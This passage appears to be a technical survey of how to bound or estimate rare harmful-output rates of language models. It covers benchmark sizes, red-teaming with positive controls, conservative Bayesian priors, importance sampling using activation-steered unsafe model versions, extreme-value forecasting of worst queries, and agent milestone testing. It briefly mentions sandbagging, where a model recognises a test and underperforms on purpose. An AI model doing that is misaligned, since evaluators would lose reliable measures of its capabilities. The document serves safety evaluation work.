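For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result and one failure are equally strong evidence when the worrying rate is 0.133%. The failure is stronger evidence at lower rates, but the clean result is stronger at higher ones, and Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against the view that they are nearly worthless. She calculates that at a worrying rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, measured in bits (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio).

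That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because both results point towards safety. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure suggests that the rate is lower, as the 0.15 in the table shows. As Kaur notes, a single failure counts against the model only below twice the crossing rate, so a clean test outweighs such a failure only in the narrow band from 0.133% to 0.267%.

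For a capability claim, a reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a success by mistake. If ε is 1%, one such success multiplies the odds by 100. Kaur warns against comparing this figure with the 0.77, because the two ratios measure different things.

### Eight test suites

Kaur then compares eight widely used test suites with these requirements. Kaur first calculates the probability of false certification, here the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes the whole suite. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, this probability is 59.4% for AdvBench, 73.1% for StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and 12.2% for the largest suite, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. At a true failure rate of 1%, it is below 5% for seven of the eight suites.

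The second calculation is statistical power, which is the chance that a comparison of two models detects that one fails half as often as the other. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the SafetyBench subset. Reaching the usual 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. So a suite that is large enough to bound one model's failure rate can still be much too small to show that a new model is safer than the old one.

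To calculate these percentages, Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite. She assumed the same harm rates for every suite, based them on sparse published estimates and treated prompts as independent. Two of the suites do not count harmful answers. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The 59.4% for AdvBench would therefore be the same for any 520 independent prompts, and is not the share of models that AdvBench has wrongly passed. Where prompts resemble each other, as they do in most real suites, the chance of false certification is higher than she calculated.

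### Red-teaming and positive controls

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to elicit failures, by experts or by software. Testers usually report its results as an attack success rate, and it is tempting to think that if strong attackers come back with nothing, the model must be safe. How far that follows depends on two success rates. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed against an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns that all fail,

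likelihood ratio = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

Kaur gives some made-up values. If q₁, the attack success rate against dangerous models, is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 1/9. A passive benchmark that has to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that. If q₁ and q₀ are both 90%, the ratio is 1 and a failed campaign provides no evidence. If they are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns provide weaker evidence than the single one in the first case. q₁ is 90% in all three pairs, so it cannot by itself determine how strong the evidence is.

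An attack may "succeed" against an acceptable model because the grader flags answers that only look dangerous, or because the attackers extract information that anybody could find in a library.

Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a model that testers know to have the failure or capability in question. They run the same procedure on it and count how often they succeed. If the acceptable model lacks the capability and the grader raises no false alarms, q₀ is zero, and the likelihood ratio of one failed campaign is the share of campaigns that fail against the control. If testers succeed against the control nine times in ten, one failed campaign on the real target cuts the odds that it has the capability to a tenth of their previous value, but if they succeed only one time in ten, it cuts them to nine tenths. Without a control, a reader cannot tell these teams apart. Kaur says that laboratories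 routinely build suitable reference models but that almost none report the success rate.

A few runs on the control do not determine q₁ precisely either. Five successes in five campaigns are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a q₁ as low as 55%, so the ratio for a failed campaign could be as high as 0.45 rather than zero.

The control also has to resemble the target. If a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), its capabilities will be harder to elicit than the control's, and the estimate of q₁ will be too high. Kaur considers q₀ even harder to estimate. A developer who can only put an upper limit on q₀ can safely use that limit, because a higher q₀ makes the evidence weaker.

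In the running example, the check that found 80% sensitivity was a positive control for the grader alone. It did not show whether the 500 prompts would elicit break-in instructions from a model that doesn't refuse. The developer could test this by running the prompts on a version of the model without refusal training. If that version also produced no failures, the 10,000 clean responses would be very weak evidence that the original model is safe.

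### Starting from ignorance

A likelihood ratio compares two rates, but the true rate could be anything from 0 to 1. A full Bayesian analysis gives every possible rate a prior weight and then updates all the weights at once. The traditional way to express ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally probable. After n clean trials, the probability that the next one is also clean is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), and each further clean trial adds one to both numbers. The probability of another n clean trials is the product

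(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × 2n/(2n + 1) = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. This is just over one half, whatever the size of n. Taken at face value, 10,000 clean responses make it roughly a coin flip whether the next 10,000 will be clean. The probability that the model gets through its first day in public, with 10 million responses, is about one in a thousand.

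Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. If the software has run for some time without failure, an observer who started with no knowledge of its reliability should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. Civil aircraft were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Before giving the software an even chance of running a billion more hours without failure, that observer would have to see it run a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

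They apply the same arithmetic to the reputation of a development method. If a method has produced five good products out of five, the ignorant observer gives the sixth only a 6/7 probability of being good. Long clean tests and good methods both raise confidence, but neither comes close to establishing the billion hours. They show that an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, and can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

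In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that computers now let engineers simulate very long tests. The doubt then shifts to whether the simulation can be trusted, and whether the test oracle, the mechanism that decides if each output is correct, can be too. They also deny that they set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although some later writers had assumed they did. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

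### The trouble with priors

An obvious objection is that the prior is arbitrary. The data soon outweigh it when there are many failures, but after a clean test it matters a great deal. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that even priors meant to express ignorance give different results. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. A uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the risk is below 1.8%. Other symmetrical priors, which put more weight near 0 and 1, can bring that limit arbitrarily close to zero. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, is a standard choice in statistics and gives a limit of about 1.9 divided by the number of trials, instead of the 3 divided by the number of trials given by the rule of three.

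Besides, none of these priors describes what anyone believes, since they all give a probability of one half to the agent harming more than half of all patients.

Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend basing the prior on real knowledge. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Suppose a doctor expects the new one to be about as risky and is 95% sure that it is no more than five times worse. A prior that fits these beliefs gives a 95% limit of 0.11% after the same 167 patients, about a sixteenth of the original limit. That may well be the better estimate, but most of the improvement comes from the doctor's beliefs. If the doctor worked for the manufacturer, a regulator would want to see exactly which beliefs the prior was based on.

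### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that specifying a complete prior always requires assessors to assume more than they know. An assessor may have grounds for being 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, but not for choosing the exact shape of a probability curve over every rate from 0 to 1. How confident the assessor should be after a clean test can depend on that shape.

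Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs they can justify. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. If the stated beliefs and the model of the tests are right, the assessor's full prior could not have led to a worse conclusion.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example that can be worked by hand. A safety system acts only when called on, and each call is one trial. Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' target of one in 100,000. The assessor then tests the weaker claim that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

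Where would a pessimist put the probability? The 75% has to go somewhere at or below one in 100,000, and the least helpful place is exactly there, where a clean test is least likely. The other 25% goes just above one in 10,000. At that point the system violates the claim but has the best possible chance of passing the test, whereas a much worse system would soon have failed. Bayes' theorem then gives, for n clean and independent tests,

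lowest confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

where θ is the prior confidence (0.75), ε the engineers' target (0.00001) and b the claimed limit (0.0001). After 10,000 clean tests the assessor can be at least 88% confident in the claim, and after about 20,500 at least 95%. The number of tests depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the target was met | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
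|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

An ordinary 95% confidence bound of one in 10,000 requires 29,956 clean tests and no prior, but it doesn't give the probability that the claim is true.

#### When tests are correlated

The table assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who doubts this, using a model in which one failure can make the next more or less likely. They show that with any such doubt, a long enough clean record can reduce confidence.

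As a run of successes grows, it eventually looks more like evidence that the test cannot reveal failures than evidence that the system is good. Suppose a system's failures are perfectly clustered, so that if the first test succeeds, all the others do too. Its chance of a clean record is nearly 100%, however long the test. A good system with independent failures at a rate of one in 100,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000.

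Suppose the assessor in the example moves 5 of the 25 percentage points from the independent bad system to a perfectly clustered one with the same failure rate. Confidence in the claim then never reaches 95%. It peaks at about 90% after some 36,000 clean tests, then falls to 85% by 100,000 and 43% by 300,000.

Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary ways this could happen: the test cases may be unrepresentatively easy, or the test oracle may be missing failures. Both could plausibly happen when a language model is tested on its developer's own prompts and graded by another model. Salako and Zhao also find that, in some circumstances, a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against perfect clustering. However, each failure greatly increases the number of tests required.

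Software that might be completely free of faults is an exception. More clean tests never reduce confidence in such software, though doubt about whether the tests are independent still limits how high that confidence can go. Salako and Zhao think a simple nuclear shutdown system might qualify, but they do not expect self-driving software built on machine learning to. A large language model is even less likely to qualify.

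#### What the worst case can and cannot settle

The prior in conservative Bayesian inference is still subjective, but the method reduces it to one or two statements that a critic can challenge, such as "we were 75% confident that the target had been met". Anyone who thinks 75% is too high can substitute 50% and recalculate the result. Nobody believes the worst-case prior, which puts all its weight on two points. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the stated constraints are the assessor's beliefs and that the two-point prior is only a pessimistic interpretation of them.

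Which prior is worst also depends on the claim, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that reusing one claim's worst-case prior for another always errs towards optimism. In the example above, suppose the assessor has seen 10,000 clean tests and wants the lowest probability that the next 10,000 will also be clean. By Salako and Muhammad's formula it is 84%, and the prior that produces it puts the pessimistic 25% at a rate of about 0.000087, which is below the claimed limit of 0.0001. An assessor who reused this prior for the original claim would be 100% confident in that claim, when the correct worst-case confidence is 88%.

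Winkler and colleagues describe a real case in which a cautious estimate understated a risk. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives in the same screening programme. Using the rule of three as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of that rate is lower, which makes the positive result stronger evidence and raises the probability to 5.3%.

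Finding evidence for θ is harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults after long use, and then allowing for doubts about the data. Developers of frontier models have no comparable record, and they change their systems often. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that every changed line of code or neural-network parameter invalidates claims based on past operation. Strigini, whom Chambers was answering, had conceded that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong. He defended the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even if nothing changes is certainly too optimistic.

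In the running example, the 0.11% bound treats the 10,000 responses as equivalent to about 2,760 independent, perfectly graded ones. Suppose the engineers were aiming for a failure rate of 0.01%. An assessor who was 50% confident before the test that they had achieved it can afterward be at least 94% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.11%. An assessor who started at 20% can be at least 80% confident, and one who started at 5% can be at least 45% confident. The developer has not yet justified any of these starting points.

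## Estimating failure rates too small to count

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, because each trial yields only a pass or a fail. A language model provides more information. Before it writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. A tester with access to these probabilities can study failures that an ordinary test would almost never produce.

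### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws responses from a second process, called the proposal, that fails much more often than the model under test, called the target. Each harmful response then gets a weight:

weight = probability under the target / probability under the proposal

Harmless responses count as zero, and the average over all the samples is the estimated failure rate. If the proposal produces a harmful response a thousand times too often, that response gets a weight of one thousandth, so the excess cancels out.

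Suppose only two of a model's possible responses to a certain prompt are failures. It writes a working attack script with probability 0.002% and gives step-by-step advice with probability 0.008%, so its failure rate is 0.01%. A tester who draws 1,000 ordinary responses has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Suppose the tester instead samples from a proposal distribution that produces the script 10% of the time and the advice 40% of the time. Dividing the model's probability by the proposal's gives each of these responses a weight of 0.0002. A run of 1,000 samples contains about 500 failures, so the estimate is about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 3% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about ten million responses to be as precise.

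A different proposal can make the estimate unreliable. If it writes the script 50% of the time but gives the advice only 0.01% of the time, the script's weight is 0.00004 and the advice's is 0.8, 20,000 times as large. Nine runs in ten contain no advice, and their estimates are about 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining runs, the estimate is at least 0.082%, more than eight times the true rate. The method is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many runs, but a developer usually has only one run. The standard error does not reveal the problem in a run without advice. It is again about 3% of the estimate, because all the failures in that run have the same small weight.

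If the proposal never gives the advice, the estimate settles at 0.002%, and more samples make it more precise without correcting the error. A common precaution is to draw a tenth of the samples from the target itself, so that no weight can exceed ten. But only about 100 of the 1,000 samples are then ordinary responses, so the advice appears in fewer than 1% of runs.

Large weights are hard to avoid with real responses, because a response may have hundreds of tokens and its weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the target gives each token a probability only 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight after 200 tokens is about 17,000.

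### Tail risk in five open models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five safety-trained open models. They first used brute force, sending each of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests 10,000 times without a jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

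The proposal was an unsafe version of each model, made by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. The difference between the activations on harmful and harmless requests gave a direction associated with refusal, which was then partly removed. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the proposal further from the target, which makes the weights more uneven. Two methods help keep the two models close. One mixes their probabilities at every token. The other has the unsafe model write only the opening and the target write the rest, so every later token has a ratio of 1 and only the opening affects the weight.

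The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single sample would give that rate exactly. Nobody can sample from the ideal proposal, so Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to find the steering strength, mixture and handover point that came closest to it. They then used that one proposal for every request to a given model.

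With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each. In those tests the method needed about 5% as many samples as ordinary sampling, and it helped most with flattery, which was rarer.

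The reported error is the average logarithm of the ratio between each estimate and the brute-force result, excluding requests for which brute force found no failures. The smallest nonzero result that 10,000 samples can give is one in 10,000, so the comparison doesn't test the method on failures much rarer than that, where a developer would most want to use it. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimate was five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check. The brute-force results are also noisy. Ten failures in 10,000 samples are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from 0.048% to 0.18%.

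The method needs access to the model's internal parameters, and errors by the AI judge that grades the responses carry over into the estimate. A refusal that the judge wrongly marks as harmful can distort the estimate especially badly. The proposal refuses less often than the target, so the refusal may have a weight above 1.

Because these estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could study how wording affects the risk of a harmful answer. They had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase it was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such gaps, so they need to be checked by ordinary sampling. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 ordinary samples per wording, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful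 answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

Proposals can also be generated without steering. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from physics that starts from one response, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours the rare property. Repeating this many times gives samples from a version of the model tilted towards that property. The paper combines several degrees of tilt, which makes one bad proposal less likely to spoil the estimate, and resamples the data to get error intervals. It demonstrates the method only on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, where the rare event was a story that is very hard to read.

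### Forecasting the worst query

A paraphrase can raise the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a developer also has to worry about queries that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst of these queries will be. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. The highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test queries might be one in 10,000, which an ordinary test would probably miss. The highest among 100,000 queries will be larger, and they aim to predict how much larger.

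They first turn each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Then they rank the scores and estimate what share of all queries would score higher than each. With 1,000 test queries, that share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

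The worst query among n should be about as bad as the level that one query in n exceeds, so setting the share to 1/n gives

forecast score = −(ln n + b) / a

With the double logarithm, a straight line means that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the size of the exponent of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the tenth highest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the highest has 10^−4, with the rest on a line between them. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst query among 100,000 should elicit the behavior about once in 60 attempts. A slightly different line, which reaches only 10^−4.5 for the highest of the 1,000 queries, would predict once in 340.

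#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Sampling enough answers to measure every elicitation probability would have taken a great deal of computation, so for most of the work they used the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for two Claude models and their versions from before safety training.

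The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts from 1,000 queries did better than forecasts from 100. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If this figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

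In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a developer needs, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities were much higher in this experiment, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the worst query would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

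They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries, each sent once, gets the harmful answer. This chance can be high even when every query has a low elicitation probability, because many small probabilities add up.

#### Assumptions about the tail

The forecasts depend on two assumptions: that test and deployment queries come from the same population, and that the line stays straight far beyond the data. Jones and colleagues support the second with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, and with an analogy to how language models improve predictably with longer training. Neither proves that the tail will be straight for a particular model. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a more general result: under weak conditions, values above a high threshold approximately follow a generalized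 Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter measures how heavy the tail is. Assuming a straight line fixes the shape at zero. Estimating the shape instead is difficult because only the few largest observations carry information about it.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the sources of error. Chance differences between sets of test queries add noise, which makes a forecast from a line through ten points too high on average. A bend in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. A rare kind of query missing from the test makes it too low, possibly by a great deal. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. Fitting a better line can't correct the forecast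 if the scores of common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

They also found the problem in real data. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and in one of the worse cases it was off by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

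Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model to reduce it. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But a model can also become more predictable by getting worse. When they trained without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses an individual score in training only when doing so would lower that score.

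Schwarzer and Niekum have tried this on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It requires deployment-sized sets of prompts for training, so they expect it to be most useful to a developer who needs many forecasts from small tests. Training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its answer, beyond the part the score covers. They checked 8,064 longer answers from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 answers and the trained version in none.

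Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the use of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm. They propose using importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives any answer a judge would call harmful, and using these estimates in the forecasts. In their test, they split 7,725 paraphrases at random, estimated the risks for 30% of them, and predicted the worst risk among the rest fairly well. However, a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups, so the test gives little evidence about how well the forecasts work for new kinds of request.

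### Lower bounds that are certain

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. They treat all possible answers as a tree. Each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities on the way there. A program explores part of the tree. Whenever it reaches harmful text, it adds the probability of reaching that point to a running total and stops exploring that branch, since any continuation of harmful text also counts as harmful.

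The total is a lower bound because the unexplored branches can only add to it. The bound has no confidence level because nothing in the calculation is random. The program first explores text that is fairly probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. If this rule works poorly, the program finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is lower, but still valid.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Using 1,000 tokens, they proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4.25 × 10^−7 at a temperature of 1.0, the most random setting they tried. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, giving a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2%. For Phi-4 and a similar question, the bounds they proved ranged from zero to about 3 × 10^−14.

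The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because a thousand tokens cover very few complete answers. The widths of the intervals imply that plain sampling had between 11 and 95. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful as soon as it contained one of three listed terms. For a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one of the terms was Scapy, a general-purpose networking tool. There, the program proved a lower bound on the chance that an answer names the tool, even if the answer goes on to explain why the user should not break in.

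A more careful judge creates a different problem if it can label the first half of an answer harmful and then label the full answer harmless. The total may then include answers that are harmless when complete, so the bound is no longer guaranteed for harm as the judge defines it.

A lower bound can refute a safety claim. For a question about robbing a bank, the highest bound was 1.34 × 10^−6, so a developer could not truthfully claim that the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt less than once in a million times at that setting. But a low bound doesn't show that a model is safe. The result of the explosives experiment was consistent with a true probability of one in two million or one in fifty. Even a bound of zero means only that the program found nothing harmful in the part of the tree it explored.

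In principle, the same tree also gives an upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of the complete answers found to be harmless. To prove a failure rate below one in a million this way, the program would have to find harmless answers that together make up more than 99.9999% of the probability. This is impractical for answers of ordinary length because a model can phrase a refusal in so many ways.

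### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the tester needs | What the result is | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Many responses and a grader | An upper bound at a stated confidence level | Too loose when failures are very rare |
| Importance sampling | Output probabilities from both models, and a proposal that often produces every important kind of failure | An estimate | Usually too low if the proposal neglects one kind |
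| Extreme-value forecasting | An elicitation probability for each query, and a tail that stays straight | A forecast of the worst query | Too low if the test lacks a rare kind of query |
| Tree search | Output probabilities, and a harm check that never reverses its verdict | A guaranteed lower bound for one prompt | Possibly far below the true rate |

Only plain sampling gives a usable upper bound. Importance sampling can also give a bound if a tenth of the samples come from the target distribution, so that no weight exceeds ten. But after n samples without a failure, that 95% bound is about 30/n, ten times the 3/n that plain sampling gives by the rule of three. Samples from the proposal distribution add nothing to the guarantee because the proposal may miss the failures that nobody foresaw, and only the samples from the target protect against those.

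An evaluator's access to the model also limits which methods they can use. An outside evaluator who sees only the model's answers can use plain sampling, or can forecast from elicitation probabilities measured by repeated sampling, though this takes many samples. Tree search and importance sampling with a steered model need output probabilities and also use the model's internal activations. Importance sampling also produces failures on purpose. This is harmless when the failure is a paragraph that only a grader reads, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test, and prefer forecasting partly for this reason.

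In the running example, the developer owns the model and can build an unsafe version of it. Suppose importance sampling on the 500 prompts gives an average failure rate of 0.002%, or 0.0025% after dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 80%. At 10 million uses a day, that would mean about 250 failures a day if the public's requests resembled the prompts, while the 0.11% bound allows 11,000. Suppose also that one prompt has an estimated failure rate of 0.8%. That prompt accounts for four fifths of the average, although there was an 85% chance that none of its 20 answers in the original test would be a failure. If the testers had not written it, the estimate would have been one fifth as large. The developer therefore keeps 0.11% as the bound and reports 0.0025% next to it, labelled as an estimate.

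## From the test to deployment

The developer's 0.11% upper bound on the failure rate per response already allows for related answers and for failures the grader misses. At 10 million responses a day, this gives an upper bound of about 11,000 failures a day.

This limit shows which failure rates the test can exclude and is not a forecast. A model that fails 20,000 times a day would pass the developer's test about once in 250 tries, so the clean result is good evidence that the model fails less often than that. But a model that fails 5,000 times a day would pass about one time in four, so the test can't rule out that rate. The developer's only forecast is still the importance-sampling estimate of about 250 failures a day.

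The figure of 11,000 is also calculated as if every use were one of the testers' prompts, but most people will want help with an email or a recipe. If only one use in a thousand is a request for help with a break-in, and the other uses never lead to such help, the limit falls to 11 failures a day. The developer has checked neither condition, so it has to keep the higher limit.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* makes the same conversion for two open models. In 100,000 uses, Gemma 3N E4B would be expected to give 5,361 harmful answers and GPT-OSS-20B 1,262. The underlying rates come from 90 prompts chosen for their risk, so these figures apply to 100,000 requests of that kind. Ordinary traffic would presumably produce far fewer failures.

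### The chance of at least one failure

For some harms, the developer cares less about the expected number of failures than about whether there will be any. If uses fail independently with probability p, then over N uses

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

At a failure rate of 0.11%, the chance of at least one failure is 10% after 100 uses and 67% after 1,000. Over a day of 10 million uses, a failure is almost certain. To keep the chance of a failure on any given day to 5%, the developer would need a failure rate below about one in 195 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 584 million trials without a failure, which is 58 times the day's uses, and this ratio is the same for any number of uses. Showing with the same confidence that a day without failures is at least as likely as not would still take 4.3 times as many failure-free trials as the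 day's uses.

The chance of at least one failure depends on whether failures are independent, but the expected number of failures doesn't, because averages add however the failures are related. Suppose the model fails only when somebody publishes a new jailbreak, with no failures for 99 days and 1.1 million on the hundredth. The average is still 11,000 a day, but the chance of a failure on any given day is 1%.

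### Repeated attempts at a task with several steps

Some harms require an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating software, to complete a series of steps. An agent may complete the whole series so rarely that testers would almost never observe a success. Testers therefore divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state just before each milestone, and count how often it passes that milestone. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with two of Google's Gemini models. On a task with four milestones, both models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone.

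*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. It counts each try at a single milestone as one attempt, and calculates the largest number of attempts at which the chance of completing the task is still no more than 1%, with 97.5% confidence. That number is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

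The calculation starts from the highest success rate that is still plausible after 40 failures. If the agent has the same success rate p at every milestone, it fails 40 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^40, which is 2.5% when p is 8.8%. At that rate, the chance of four successes in four attempts is p^4, or about one in 16,600.

An agent that always returns to the start needs four successes in a row. Among B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a run could fall, so its chance of finishing is at most

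(B − 3) × p^4

which is just under 1% for 169 attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere among its attempts. Ten attempts contain 210 different sets of four, but only seven runs of four in a row. In 169 attempts there are about 33 million sets and 166 runs. With p at 8.8%, an agent that keeps its progress has a 0.8% chance of finishing within 10 attempts and a 1.2% chance within 11. Within 169 attempts it would finish more than 99.9% of the time. The same 40 failures therefore support a 1% limit for one agent and are compatible with near-certain success for the other.

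Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have a computer-assisted proof that raises the 169 to 185, probably because a new run can start only after the last one has failed. The figure of 10 is exact. The gap between the two rules widens as the agent gets more attempts. For a million attempts and a risk limit of one in 10,000, a clean test needs about 1,200 trials under the first rule and about 16 million under the second. An agent that can save its files will often keep much of its progress, so the second, less favourable rule may be more realistic for software tasks.

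Both limits depend on an assumption that the test doesn't check, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. At each milestone, the agent's chance of success in deployment must be no higher than its chance from the state the testers prepared, whatever has happened before. An agent would break this assumption if it learned from its failures or reached a milestone in a better state than the prepared one. The limits also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route.

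A shared cause can produce the same error. For example, a task might have two milestones and a target whose software is out of date 8.8% of the time. Every attempt succeeds if the software is out of date, and none does otherwise. A test on fresh targets finds a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone, which would imply a 0.8% chance of passing both in two attempts if the successes were independent. The true chance is 8.8%, because the second success is certain once the first has happened.

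### When test prompts differ from real requests

The transport assumption is one case of a more general requirement. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of requests puts no upper bound on the failure rate under another unless an assumption links the two. In her proof, the requests that cause failures are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all real use.

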